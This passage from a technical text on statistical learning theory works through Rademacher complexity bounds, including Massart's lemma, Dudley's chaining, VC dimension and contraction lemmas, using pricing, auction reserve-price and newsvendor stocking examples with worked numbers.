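We can also calculate the complexity exactly for thresholds like these. The signed total of the pattern in which the first k customers buy is $\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_k$, which is the position after k steps of a random walk that starts at zero and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. The largest signed total is the highest point the walk reaches in n steps. With three customers there are eight equally likely walks, and their highest points are 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 1, so the complexity is 1/3.

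*How Far Might We Walk at Random?* (Finch, 2018) gives the probability that the walk's highest point is k as $2^{-n}$ times the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{\lfloor(n-k)/2\rfloor}$. For large n, the average highest point is close to $\sqrt{2n/\pi}-\tfrac12$. Dividing by n gives a complexity of about $0.80/\sqrt n$, or 0.0079 for 10,000 customers.

The bound from Massart's lemma is therefore 2.7 times too high at this sample size, and the ratio grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. For prices, the exact value for the patterns is an upper bound that can be nearly attained. If the valuations are all different but close to 1, the prices that separate them are also close to 1, so multiplying by p changes almost nothing.

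The figure of 0.80 also applies when the steps vary in size. Comtet and Majumdar, in *Precise Asymptotics for a Random Walker's Maximum*, show that the leading term of the expected maximum is $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ times the standard deviation of a step, for any symmetric density of steps. If customers buy different quantities, independently of their valuations, the steps of the walk have random lengths and the complexity still falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

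Symmetrisation bounds the expected worst gap by twice the exact complexity, or 0.016. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality from the previous section gives 0.009 for the same sample size, so it is the better choice for a seller with a single price to set. Thresholds are useful here because they let us compare the general methods with a known answer.

### Covering the patterns

Massart's lemma counts two patterns separately even if they differ for only one of 10,000 customers. To avoid this, we can replace the full set of patterns with a smaller set that approximates it. A set of patterns is a cover at distance ε if every pattern in the full set lies within ε of some pattern in the cover. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest such cover.

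The simplest use of this idea takes a single cover. Measure distance by the share of customers for whom two patterns differ. Replacing a pattern by its nearest neighbour in the cover changes the signed average by at most ε, and Massart's lemma handles the cover itself. Rebeschini, in *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining*, proves a bound of this form, and Anderson and Towsner also have a single-cover version of their centred bound. For the price patterns, the result is

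$$\hat R_n\;\le\;\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 customers and ε = 0.0014, one pattern can represent itself and 14 neighbours on either side. A cover then needs 345 patterns instead of 10,001, and the bound is 0.0014 + 0.0171 = 0.0185. This is better than 0.021, but the bound still contains the logarithm of n, because keeping ε no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$ requires a cover of roughly $\sqrt n$ patterns, and the logarithm of $\sqrt n$ is half the logarithm of n.

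The bound is loose at the step that replaces a pattern by its neighbour. That step allows for the worst case, in which the random signs agree with the difference between the two patterns for every customer, and this almost never happens. The differences form a finite set of short vectors, so Massart's lemma can bound their signed averages too. Repeating this over finer and finer covers is called chaining, and it leads to Dudley's bound.

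### Dudley's bound

Let A be a bounded set of vectors with n entries. From here on, the distance between two vectors is the root mean square of their differences,

$$\|a-b\|=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(a_i-b_i)^2},$$

and N(ε) is the covering number of A for this distance. Let B be the largest value of $\|a\|$ in A. Then for any α between 0 and B/2,

$$\hat R_n\;\le\;4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{B/2}\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon.$$

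The proof below follows the same steps as Kakade's *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers* and Szepesvári's lecture notes, *Theoretical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2023).

Choose distances that halve each time, $\varepsilon_j=B/2^j$, and for each one take a smallest cover $T_j$. At distance $\varepsilon_0=B$, the zero vector alone is enough. For any a in A, write $a_j$ for the member of $T_j$ nearest to a, with $a_0=0$. Then for any number of covers m,

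$$a=(a-a_m)+\sum_{j=1}^m(a_j-a_{j-1}).$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate vector appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. We start at zero and move to a rough approximation of a, then to one twice as fine, and so on until the last cover. Each move is a link in the chain. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can bound the links one at a time.

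The remainder $a-a_m$ has root mean square at most $\varepsilon_m$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its signed average is at most $\varepsilon_m$ for any pattern of signs.

For link j, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|a_j-a_{j-1}\|\;\le\;\|a_j-a\|+\|a-a_{j-1}\|\;\le\;\varepsilon_j+\varepsilon_{j-1}=3\varepsilon_j.$$

The Euclidean length, which Massart's lemma uses, is therefore at most $3\varepsilon_j\sqrt n$. Write $N_j$ for the size of $T_j$. A link is determined by its two ends, so there are at most $N_jN_{j-1}$ different links, which is at most $N_j^2$. The lemma bounds the expected largest signed average over them by

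$$\frac{3\varepsilon_j\sqrt n\,\sqrt{2\ln N_j^2}}{n}=6\,\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_j}{n}}.$$

Early links are long, but there are few of them. Later links are numerous, but each is short. Adding everything up gives

$$\hat R_n\;\le\;\varepsilon_m+6\sum_{j=1}^m\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon_j)}{n}}.$$

To turn the sum into an integral, we write $\varepsilon_j$ as $2(\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_{j+1})$, which raises the constant from 6 to 12. Each term is then the area of a rectangle over the interval from $\varepsilon_{j+1}$ to $\varepsilon_j$. Covering numbers never increase with distance, so $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ is at least the rectangle's height throughout the interval, and the integral from $\varepsilon_{m+1}$ to B/2 is at least as large as the sum. Let m be the largest number with $\varepsilon_m\ge2\alpha$. Then $\varepsilon_{m+1}$ is at least α and $\varepsilon_m$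 is below 4α, which gives the bound.

Richard Dudley introduced entropy integrals in 1967 for Gaussian processes, which use normal random variables in place of signs. Sonoda and colleagues have since proved the bound above in Lean with exactly these constants and limits. Zhang and colleagues proved a more general theorem, with a constant of 12√2, for any process whose differences have tails no heavier than those of a normal variable. They note that textbooks often don't specify the constant. The last step of the proof is easy to get wrong. In their project, a human reviewer found that one of the statements the AI agent had failed to prove was false, because it used a rectangle to bound the integral of a function that was not monotone.

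Versions of this bound can look different because they define distance differently. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), for example, does not divide by n inside the square root, so it has $4\alpha/\sqrt n$ and $12/n$ where the formula above has 4α and $12/\sqrt n$. The bound is the same.

### A better rate and a worse number

Two price patterns that differ for m customers are at a distance of $\sqrt{m/n}$. A pattern in the cover can therefore stand for about ε²n patterns on either side, and N(ε) is about 1/(2ε²). This number does not depend on n, which is why the logarithm of n disappears. The covering number reaches 1 at ε = 1/√2, and the integral up to there is

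$$\int_0^{1/\sqrt2}\sqrt{\ln\frac1{2\varepsilon^2}}\;d\varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt\pi}{2}\approx0.886.$$

The integral converges at zero, so we can set α = 0. Kakade and Szepesvári both state the bound with no upper limit on the distance, and in that form it gives 12 × 0.886/√n, or 10.6/√n.

This rate is optimal. Sarkar, in *Uniform Law of Large Numbers*, makes the same comparison for estimating a distribution function. The lemma for finite classes gives $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, while chaining gives $1/\sqrt n$, a rate no method can improve on.

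For 10,000 customers, however, Dudley's bound is about 0.11, five times the 0.021 from Massart's lemma and more than thirteen times the exact value. (The constant 12√2 would give 0.15.) Chaining replaces the factor $\sqrt{\ln(n+1)/2}$, which is only 2.1 at this sample size, with 10.6. Dudley's bound becomes the smaller of the two only when ln n exceeds 226, which takes about $10^{98}$ customers, so Massart's lemma gives a better guarantee on any real data set despite its worse rate.

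Most of the constant comes from convenient steps in the proof, and several changes reduce it. Centring the patterns, so that B = ½, and stopping the integral at B/2 = ¼ cuts the bound to 0.059. Keeping the sum with its constant of 6, instead of turning it into an integral, gives 0.053.

Building the chain backwards, as Sarkar does, improves the bound more. The chain starts at the pattern in the finest cover that is nearest to a, then moves to the nearest member of the next coarser cover, measured from the pattern just reached and not from a. Each member of a cover then has one successor, so there are $N_j$ links instead of $N_jN_{j-1}$, and none is longer than $2\varepsilon_j$. The constant falls from 6 to 2√2, or 2.83, and the bound falls to 0.025. The bound then becomes tighter than Massart's lemma at around 400,000 customers.

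The distances don't have to halve either. With 10,000 customers, it is best to use a single intermediate cover at distance 0.08, which has 78 patterns. Massart's lemma gives 0.0148 for the cover and 0.0034 for the links from it to all 10,001 patterns, for a total of 0.018.

| Method, for 10,000 customers | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Exact value for the patterns | 0.0079 |
| One intermediate cover, two uses of Massart's lemma | 0.0182 |
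| One cover, neighbours bounded by their distance | 0.0185 |
| Massart's lemma, centred | 0.0215 |
| Halving distances, chain built backwards | 0.025 |
| Dudley's integral, centred and stopped at ¼ | 0.059 |
| Dudley's integral over all distances | 0.11 |

### Other yes-or-no rules: the VC dimension

The argument for prices used the facts that a sample allows few patterns and that these patterns have small covers. Both facts hold for a much wider range of rules. A class of yes-or-no rules shatters a set of points if it can produce every pattern of answers on them. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can shatter.

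The rules "the customer buys at price p" have VC dimension 1. A single customer can buy or not buy, depending on the price, but with two customers, no price makes the one with the lower valuation buy while the other does not.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma says that a class of VC dimension d produces at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^d\binom nk\;\le\;\Big(\frac{en}d\Big)^d$$

patterns on n ≥ d points. For d = 1 the sum is n + 1, the number we found for prices. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, there are at most about $2\times10^{34}$ patterns, out of $2^{10{,}000}$ conceivable ones. Rebeschini and Sarkar both combine this count with Massart's lemma to get

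$$\hat R_n\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(en/d)}{n}}.$$

Centring halves the bound, to 0.063 in this example.

To remove the logarithm by chaining, we need covering numbers that do not grow with n. It is easier to count a packing, which is a set of patterns that are all at least some distance apart. If no further pattern fits into a packing, every pattern in the class lies within that distance of a member, so the packing is also a cover. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) states David Haussler's theorem that if any two patterns differ on at least a share s of the points, there are at most

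$$e(d+1)\Big(\frac{2e}{s}\Big)^d$$

of them. The size of the sample does not appear.

Haussler's proof is difficult, but *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) has a short argument for a slightly weaker bound. Take K patterns, any two of which differ on more than a share s of the points, and draw m points at random. The probability that a given pair agrees on all m is at most $(1-s)^m$, which is less than $e^{-sm}$. There are fewer than K²/2 pairs, so with m = (2/s) ln K the probability that any pair agrees everywhere is below one half. Some choice of m points therefore tells all K patterns apart. But the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows at most $(em/d)^d$ patterns on m points, so

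$$K\;\le\;\Big(\frac{2e\ln K}{s\,d}\Big)^d.$$

K appears on both sides of the inequality, but the left side grows faster with K, so the inequality bounds K in terms of s and d alone.

Haussler also found classes that need nearly as many patterns as the theorem allows. According to *VC bounds on the cardinality of nearly orthogonal function classes* (2010), later work showed that the best constant to use in place of 2e lies between 1 and 2e.

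The root-mean-square distance between two yes-or-no patterns is the square root of the share of points on which they differ. Putting s = ε² into Haussler's theorem gives

$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\;\le\;1+\ln(d+1)+d\ln\frac{2e}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The right-hand side is roughly proportional to d, and its square root has a finite integral down to zero, so Dudley's bound is a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) attributes the best possible worst-case sample size for such classes to the combination of Dudley's chaining, Haussler's covers and bounds by Michel Talagrand. Up to constants, keeping the worst gap to at most t takes d/t² observations, plus a term for the probability of failure.

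The constant is large again. For d = 10, the centred integral up to ¼ gives $7.8\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.245 for 10,000 observations, compared with 0.063 from counting patterns. Dudley's bound would be smaller only if $n/d$ exceeded $10^{51}$. A refined chain would do better, but many uses of the theorem need only the rate. The comparison can also change for richer classes, where chaining can improve the power of n as well.

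### Reserve prices that depend on features

Online advertising exchanges sell each advertising slot in an auction, and the seller can set a different reserve price, the lowest they will accept, each time. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2016), in *Learning Algorithms for Second-Price Auctions with Reserve*, study how to choose the reserve price from past auctions. In a second-price auction without a reserve price, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Let r be the reserve price, b the highest bid and b′ the second-highest. If r is below b′, the winner pays b′. If r is between b′ and b, the winner pays r. If r is above b, nobody buys.

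Using one reserve price for all auctions still gives a simple class. The VC dimension extends to numerical outcomes if we set a target for each point and ask whether the outcome reaches it. The largest number of points that a class can shatter in this sense is its pseudo-dimension. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) shows that a common reserve price cannot shatter three auctions. The reserves for which one auction's revenue reaches a positive target form an interval. Three intervals have six endpoints, which divide the line into at most seven pieces, but shattering three auctions requires eight patterns.

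Mohri and Muñoz Medina let the reserve be a function h(x) of features x, such as a user's location or age. The step that opened this section now fails, because the price differs between auctions and no longer comes out of the signed average. They instead split the cost, which is minus the revenue, into two parts:

$$\ell_1(r)=\begin{cases}-b'&\text{if }r<b'\\-r&\text{if }b'\le r\le b\\-b&\text{if }r>b\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \ell_2(r)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }r\le b\\ b&\text{if }r>b.\end{cases}$$

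The first part is the cost in an auction where the winner pays its full bid when the reserve is too high, instead of walking away. It is continuous in r with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so by the contraction lemma its complexity is at most that of the class H of reserve-price functions. The second part is the jump. It is the highest bid times the answer to the question whether the reserve exceeds that bid. If no bid exceeds M, contraction takes out a factor of M and leaves yes-or-no patterns, whose VC dimension is at most the pseudo-dimension d of H. Counting the patterns and applying Massart's lemma gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in H,

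$$C(h)\;\le\;\hat C(h)+2R_n(H)+2M\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(en/d)}{n}}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The theorem requires auctions to be independent of one another, but bidders within an auction may influence each other or follow different distributions. It also requires a record of the highest bid in each auction, including auctions where the item did not sell.

Suppose the reserve is a weighted sum of ten features, with M = 1 and 10,000 auctions, and the length of the weight vector times that of the longest feature vector is at most 1. Sonoda and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the complexity of such weighted sums is at most that product divided by √n, here 0.01. The pseudo-dimension is 10, so the jump contributes 0.126. Doubling these two values gives the first two terms of the bound, 0.020 and 0.252, and the third is 0.012 for δ = 0.05. Most of the bound therefore comes from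 the jump. Centring the patterns halves the jump term to 0.126, while replacing the count by Dudley's integral with the constant 12 would raise it to 0.49.

Splitting the cost also gives a slightly looser bound than the simpler argument, where that argument applies. With one bidder and one price for everybody, the continuous part has a complexity of at most $0.40/\sqrt n$ and the jump at most $0.80/\sqrt n$, for a total of at most $1.20/\sqrt n$. Taking the price out of the average gave a bound of $0.80/\sqrt n$.

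The jump also makes the optimisation hard. In classification, a common remedy is to replace a discontinuous loss with a convex one that is easier to minimise. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that this cannot work for revenue. Suppose a share q of customers value an item at 0.4 and the others value it at 1. The best price is 0.4 if q is above 0.6, and 1 if q is below 0.6. When q is exactly 0.6, a convex replacement with the same best prices must have a constant average over customers for all prices between 0.4 and 1. Only functions that do not depend on the price meet this condition for every pair of valuations. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore use a replacement that is Lipschitz but not convex, write it as the difference of two convex functions, and search among its local minima.

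## Stock orders when every item has its own costs: contraction observation by observation

A distributor has to decide how much of each item to stock before it knows how much customers will want. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who buys copies in the morning and cannot return the unsold ones in the evening. If the seller orders q copies and demand is D, the cost is

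$$c(q)=o\,\max(q-D,0)+u\,\max(D-q,0),$$

where o is the cost per unit left over and u the cost per unit short. An extra copy costs o if nobody wants it and saves u if somebody does. The best fixed order is therefore the quantity that covers demand with probability u/(o + u), or 75% if a missing copy costs three times as much as an unsold one.

Our distributor stocks many items and uses one linear rule for all of them. It orders w·x units, where x is a vector of features such as last month's sales and the season, and w is a vector of weights. For each of n past orders it knows the features $x_i$, the demand $D_i$ and the unit costs $o_i$ and $u_i$. It knows the demand even for items that ran out, because customers order in writing. It chooses the weights with the lowest sample cost, which a linear programme can find.

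Unlike revenue at a price, this cost has no jumps. Ordering one more unit changes the cost of order i by at most $L_i=\max(o_i,u_i)$, so $L_i$ is its Lipschitz constant. The constants can differ widely, because a missing pump part can stop a factory and so cost far more than a missing box of screws. Suppose that of 1,000 past orders, 990 have a constant of 1 euro per unit and 10 have a constant of 50 euros per unit. Feature vectors have length at most 1, weight vectors have length at most 100, and orders and demand lie between 0 and 100 units.

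### Replacing one cost at a time

The contraction lemma takes the costs out of the signed average and leaves only the decisions. Let $\varphi_i(a)$ be the cost of decision a on observation i, and suppose that $|\varphi_i(a)-\varphi_i(b)|\le L|a-b|$ for all a and b. Then, for any fixed sample,

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\varphi_i(\pi(x_i))\;\le\;L\;\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\pi(x_i).$$

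The proof replaces one cost at a time. Start with observation 1, hold the other signs fixed, and write A(π) for the sum of all the other terms. The sign $\sigma_1$ is plus or minus with equal probability, so averaging over it gives

$$\tfrac12\sup_{\pi}\big\{A(\pi)+\varphi_1(\pi(x_1))\big\}+\tfrac12\sup_{\pi'}\big\{A(\pi')-\varphi_1(\pi'(x_1))\big\}$$
$$=\tfrac12\sup_{\pi,\pi'}\big\{A(\pi)+A(\pi')+\varphi_1(\pi(x_1))-\varphi_1(\pi'(x_1))\big\}.$$

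The difference between the two costs is at most $L|\pi(x_1)-\pi'(x_1)|$. We can then drop the absolute value. Exchanging π and π′ reverses the sign of the difference and leaves A(π) + A(π′) as it was, so the supremum is the same with or without the bars. This leaves

$$\tfrac12\sup_{\pi,\pi'}\big\{A(\pi)+A(\pi')+L\,\pi(x_1)-L\,\pi'(x_1)\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_1}\sup_\pi\big\{A(\pi)+\sigma_1L\,\pi(x_1)\big\}.$$

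We have now replaced the cost of observation 1 with L times the decision. The argument holds whatever A contains, so we can repeat it for observation 2, with the new term for observation 1 included in A, and continue to the end of the sample.

Each replacement uses the Lipschitz constant of one observation only. If observation i has its own constant $L_i$, the same steps therefore prove

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\varphi_i(\pi(x_i))\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,L_i\,\pi(x_i).$$

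The constants stay inside the sum as weights on the decisions. Meir and Zhang (2003) state the lemma in this form in *Generalization Error Bounds for Bayesian Mixture Algorithms*. It refines a theorem from Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand's 1991 book on probability in Banach spaces. The older version for absolute values has an extra factor of 2 and requires every cost to be zero at decision zero. The newsvendor's cost doesn't meet this requirement, because an order of zero costs $u_iD_i$.

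The gap between the two sides of the lemma depends on the costs. If demand always exceeds the order, the cost is $u_i(D_i-q)$. The signed sum of the $u_iD_i$ has expectation zero, so the two sides are equal when $L_i=u_i$. But suppose demand is always 10, both unit costs are 1, and the rules are "order 9" and "order 11". Both rules always cost 1, so the complexity of the costs is zero, while the complexity of the orders is positive.

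### Recent versions of the lemma

*Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) extends the lemma to costs that are Lipschitz in some function of the decision. Suppose the supplier ships only whole pallets of 100 units. Ordering 101 units brings a second pallet, so the cost jumps and has no Lipschitz constant in the order. It still changes by at most $100L_i$ per pallet, so the complexity of the costs is at most that of the pallet counts weighted by $100L_i$. The 2025 proof follows the steps above. Meir and Zhang's lemma already covers this case, because it bounds the complexity of one family of functions by that of another whenever changes in the first never exceed changes in the second.

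Many authors still use one constant for all observations. *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Revenue Optimization in Second-Price Auctions with Reserve* (2013) proves the lemma with a different cost function for each auction but a shared constant, which is enough for reserve prices. *MultiRisk* (2025), on setting score thresholds to control several risks, starts with a separate multiplier for every observation. It then replaces each with the largest possible value and applies Ledoux and Talagrand's version, which has a factor of 2. Neither step is necessary, because the multipliers are already weights inside the sum.

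*A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (2016) proves a corresponding contraction inequality for decisions with several components, such as predicted travel times on many roads. The inequality usually includes a factor of √2, but *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this factor disappears when there is only one component.

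### A root mean square instead of a maximum

For linear rules whose weight vector has length at most W, we can bound the weighted complexity directly. Among all such vectors, the one with the largest product with $\sum_i\sigma_iL_ix_i$ points in the same direction, so the supremum is W times the length of that sum. Jensen's inequality bounds the expected length by the square root of the expected squared length. When we expand the square, the cross terms contain $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ and have expectation zero. This gives

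$$\frac Wn\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iL_ix_i\Big\|\;\le\;\frac W{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL_i^2\|x_i\|^2}.$$

The second square root is the root mean square of $L_i$ times the length of the features. By the vector version of Khintchine's inequality, the bound is at most √2 times the exact value on the left.

If all feature vectors have length 1, the distributor's root mean square is

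$$\sqrt{\frac{990\times1^2+10\times50^2}{1{,}000}}=5.1.$$

With separate constants, the complexity is at most 100 × 5.1/√1,000 = 16 euros per order. The lemma with a single constant replaces 5.1 with the largest constant, 50, which gives 158 euros. Symmetrisation doubles these bounds to 32 and 316 euros. Even a rule that misses demand by 100 units every time costs only 149 euros on average, so the bound of 316 euros is useless. Reducing it to 32 euros would take 96 times as many orders.

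The bound depends on the product of each item's constant and the length of its feature vector. If the ten expensive items sell in small quantities and have feature vectors of length 0.1, each contributes 5² instead of 50², and the root mean square falls to 1.1, while the maximum constant remains 50.

The weights also work with other classes of rules. For a finite list of rules, Massart's lemma applies to the vectors with entries $L_i\pi(x_i)$, and the expensive items affect the bound only through the lengths of these vectors.

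### Constants that depend on the data

The contraction lemma holds for any fixed sample, as Jiao and colleagues point out, so the constants may be random. The distributor's penalty for running out might rise with the size of the customer's order, so that $L_i$ depends on $D_i$, and expensive items might have unusual features. This is harmless as long as $L_i$ comes from observation i alone. Averaging over samples then gives a bound of

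$$R_n\;\le\;\frac W{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[L^2\|x\|^2\big]}.$$

Suppose $L_i$ depends on the other observations because the distributor divides each item's costs by the average demand in its product group, estimated from the same 1,000 orders, so that popular groups do not dominate. Symmetrisation, which comes before contraction, fails here, as it does for any cost function fitted on the same sample. The contraction step itself still works, because the divisors are constants once the sample is fixed. The distributor can estimate the divisors on one half of the data and choose the weights on the other, which multiplies the complexity bound by about √2. Inverse-probability weights with estimated probabilities need the same care, as do constants that depend on a fitted model. A single divisor for all costs needs no split, because it scales both sides of the bound equally.

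### Rare large costs and the deviation term

The deviation term from McDiarmid's inequality still depends on the largest possible cost B, which is 50 × 100 = 5,000 euros for an expensive item. For 1,000 orders and δ = 0.05, the term is then 194 euros, six times the 32 euros from the complexity.

The deviation term is much smaller if the distributor fixed the list of items in advance. Changing one observation then changes only the features and demand for that item, so for 990 of the orders it moves the average cost by at most 100/n euros instead of 5,000/n. McDiarmid's inequality uses the sum of the squares of these amounts, so the root mean square of the items' cost ranges, 510 euros, replaces B, and the deviation term falls to 20 euros. The guarantee now applies to the expected cost of ordering these 1,000 items again. If the items are themselves a random draw, any observation could have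 been an expensive item, so this reduction no longer applies.

For random draws, an inequality by Olivier Bousquet does better than McDiarmid's because it uses the variance of the costs. *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2014) builds its bounds on this inequality. Let G be the expected worst gap and s² the largest variance of any rule's cost. In its usual simplified form, the inequality bounds the deviation, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

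$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)\,(s^2+2BG)}n}+\frac{B\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

Here s is at most 510 euros and G at most 32 euros, which gives 64 euros.

| Term in the bound, for 1,000 orders | Euros per order |
|---|---|
| Twice the complexity, largest constant | 316 |
| Twice the complexity, separate constants | 32 |
| Deviation, random items, McDiarmid | 194 |
| Deviation, random items, Bousquet | 64 |
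| Deviation, items fixed in advance, McDiarmid | 20 |

Sometimes costs have no upper limit. Suppose $L_i$ exceeds t euros with probability $t^{-3}$ for every t above 1. Its root mean square is 1.73, whatever the sample size, while the largest constant averages about 13.5 among 1,000 orders and 135 among a million. The complexity bound with separate constants falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and the bound with the largest constant falls only as $n^{-1/6}$. Heavier tails can make the mean square infinite. If the probability is $t^{-1.5}$, for example, the bound with separate constants still falls, as $n^{-1/3}$, but the bound with the largest constant grows with the sample size.

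McDiarmid's inequality needs a finite B, which we can get by counting every cost above 1,000 euros as 1,000. This truncation does not increase any Lipschitz constant, so the complexity bound still holds, and the deviation term is 39 euros. In the example with $t^{-3}$, truncation lowers the true cost of any rule by at most 0.50 euros, which we add back to the bound. The distributor can still minimise the original sample cost, because the truncated one is never higher. But it has to know how heavy the tail is, and a sample of a thousand orders cannot rule out a rare item whose shortage would cost a million euros.

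Meir and Zhang avoid truncation with a moment condition. They require a number M such that, for every λ > 0,

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\,\sup_\pi\cosh\big(2\lambda\,c(\pi,Z)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda^2M^2}2,$$

and obtain a deviation term of $M\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. Costs can be unbounded under this condition if their tails are as light as those of a normal variable. Power-law costs fail it, because the expectation on the left is infinite. For costs between 0 and B the condition holds with M = 2B, which makes the deviation term four times McDiarmid's.

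### Squared error: a slope that grows with the error

The cost of a shortage may grow disproportionately with its size. If the cost is $(q-D)^2$, its slope is twice the error, so no single constant bounds the slope for all errors. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds* handles this with a limit on the cost. Since $a^2-b^2=(a-b)(a+b)$, a squared error that never exceeds C has a slope of at most 2√C.

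If the problem is rescaled so that demand lies between 0 and 1 and the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, predictions lie between −1 and 1, the error is at most 2 and the slope is at most 4. For 1,000 orders, the expected regret is at most 2 × 4/√1,000 ≈ 0.25. This bound is poor because it uses the slope of the worst rule at its worst error, while the rules the distributor might actually choose have small errors and small slopes.

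Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, make use of this. They call a cost φ H-smooth if its slope changes by at most H per unit. A smooth cost that is never negative must be flat wherever it is small. To see this, move a distance s from the point t. Smoothness gives

$$0\;\le\;\varphi(t+s)\;\le\;\varphi(t)+\varphi'(t)\,s+\frac H2s^2.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s=-\varphi'(t)/H$, where it equals $\varphi(t)-\varphi'(t)^2/(2H)$. This cannot be negative, so

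$$|\varphi'(t)|\;\le\;\sqrt{2H\,\varphi(t)}.$$

Srebro and colleagues prove it with 4H in place of 2H. Squared error has H = 2 and satisfies the bound above with equality.

We can now use these slopes as the constants in the contraction lemma. Let $\tau_i$ be the highest cost that any rule in the class has on observation i. For a convex smooth cost, $L_i=\sqrt{2H\tau_i}$ is a valid constant, and linear rules with features of length at most 1 have complexity of at most

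$$\frac W{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{2H}n\sum_{i=1}^n\tau_i}.$$

An average of costs has now replaced the average of the squared slopes. *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* proves the same lemma without convexity, with 12H in place of 2H. Its learner starts from an existing rule and adjusts it with the new data. A distributor that opens a second warehouse could start from the first warehouse's rule. The lower that rule's cost at the new warehouse, the smaller the bound on the gap. If the cost is zero, the gap is zero.

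Without a good rule to start from, the class contains bad rules and the $\tau_i$ are large. Srebro and colleagues therefore consider only rules whose sample cost is at most r. They show that the complexity of the costs of these rules is at most about $\sqrt{Hr}$ times the complexity R of the predictions, up to logarithmic factors. They define R with an absolute value and take its maximum over all possible samples. The proof uses covering numbers and a version of Dudley's integral.

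A rough calculation leads to their result. Write C* for the lowest true cost in the class and C for that of the chosen rule. If the relevant slope is about $\sqrt{4HC}$, the Lipschitz bound becomes $C\le C^*+4\sqrt{HC}\,R$. The unknown C appears on both sides, and solving for it gives

$$C\;\le\;C^*+4\sqrt{HC^*}\,R+16HR^2.$$

With R = W/√n, the regret is of order $W\sqrt{HC^*/n}+HW^2/n$. If some rule predicts demand perfectly, C* = 0 and only the 1/n term remains. Otherwise the 1/n term is the larger of the two until n reaches about $HW^2/C^*$, which is 200 observations for H = 2, W = 1 and C* = 0.01.

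The full theorem has factors of up to $\log^3n$ and a constant that Srebro and colleagues show only to be at most 100,000. If the constant is 100,000 and C* = 0, the bound does not fall below 1 until there are about two billion orders. They have a much better bound for weights chosen instead by going through the orders once, taking a gradient step after each, and averaging the resulting weight vectors. For squared error with W = 1, the expected regret is then at most $4/n+2\sqrt{C^*/n}$, provided the distributor knows C* or an upper bound on it when setting the step size. At 1,000 orders this is 0.004 if C* = 0 and 0.010 if C* = 0.01, compared with 0.25 from the Lipschitz bound.

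Srebro and colleagues also compare the rates for different costs, up to constants and logarithms:

| Cost | d features | Any number of features, weights of bounded length |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, such as the newsvendor's | $d/n+\sqrt{dC^*/n}$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Smooth | $d/n+\sqrt{dC^*/n}$ | $1/n+\sqrt{C^*/n}$ |
| Squared error | $d/n$ | $1/n+\sqrt{C^*/n}$ |

The newsvendor's cost has a kink where the order equals demand, and its slope does not shrink as the cost approaches zero. With many features, this rules out the faster rate. Suppose there are 2n items that sell equally often, each with a feature of its own and unit costs of 1. Demand for each item is either always $a=1/\sqrt{2n}$ above a known level or always a below it. A weight vector of length 1 predicts every deviation exactly, so C* = 0. A sample of n orders includes at most half the items, so the distributor must guess the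 direction for the rest. Averaged over the possible directions, its expected cost is at least a/2, which is 0.011 at n = 1,000 and falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Up to scaling, this is the example of Srebro and colleagues. Under squared error, ordering the known level for an unseen item gives a loss of only a² = 1/(2n).

### Regularising by the Lipschitz norm

So far the Lipschitz constant has described how the cost changes with the decision. Distributionally robust optimisation depends instead on how the cost changes with the data. This method chooses the rule with the lowest worst-case expected cost over all distributions close to the sample. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance of order 1, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

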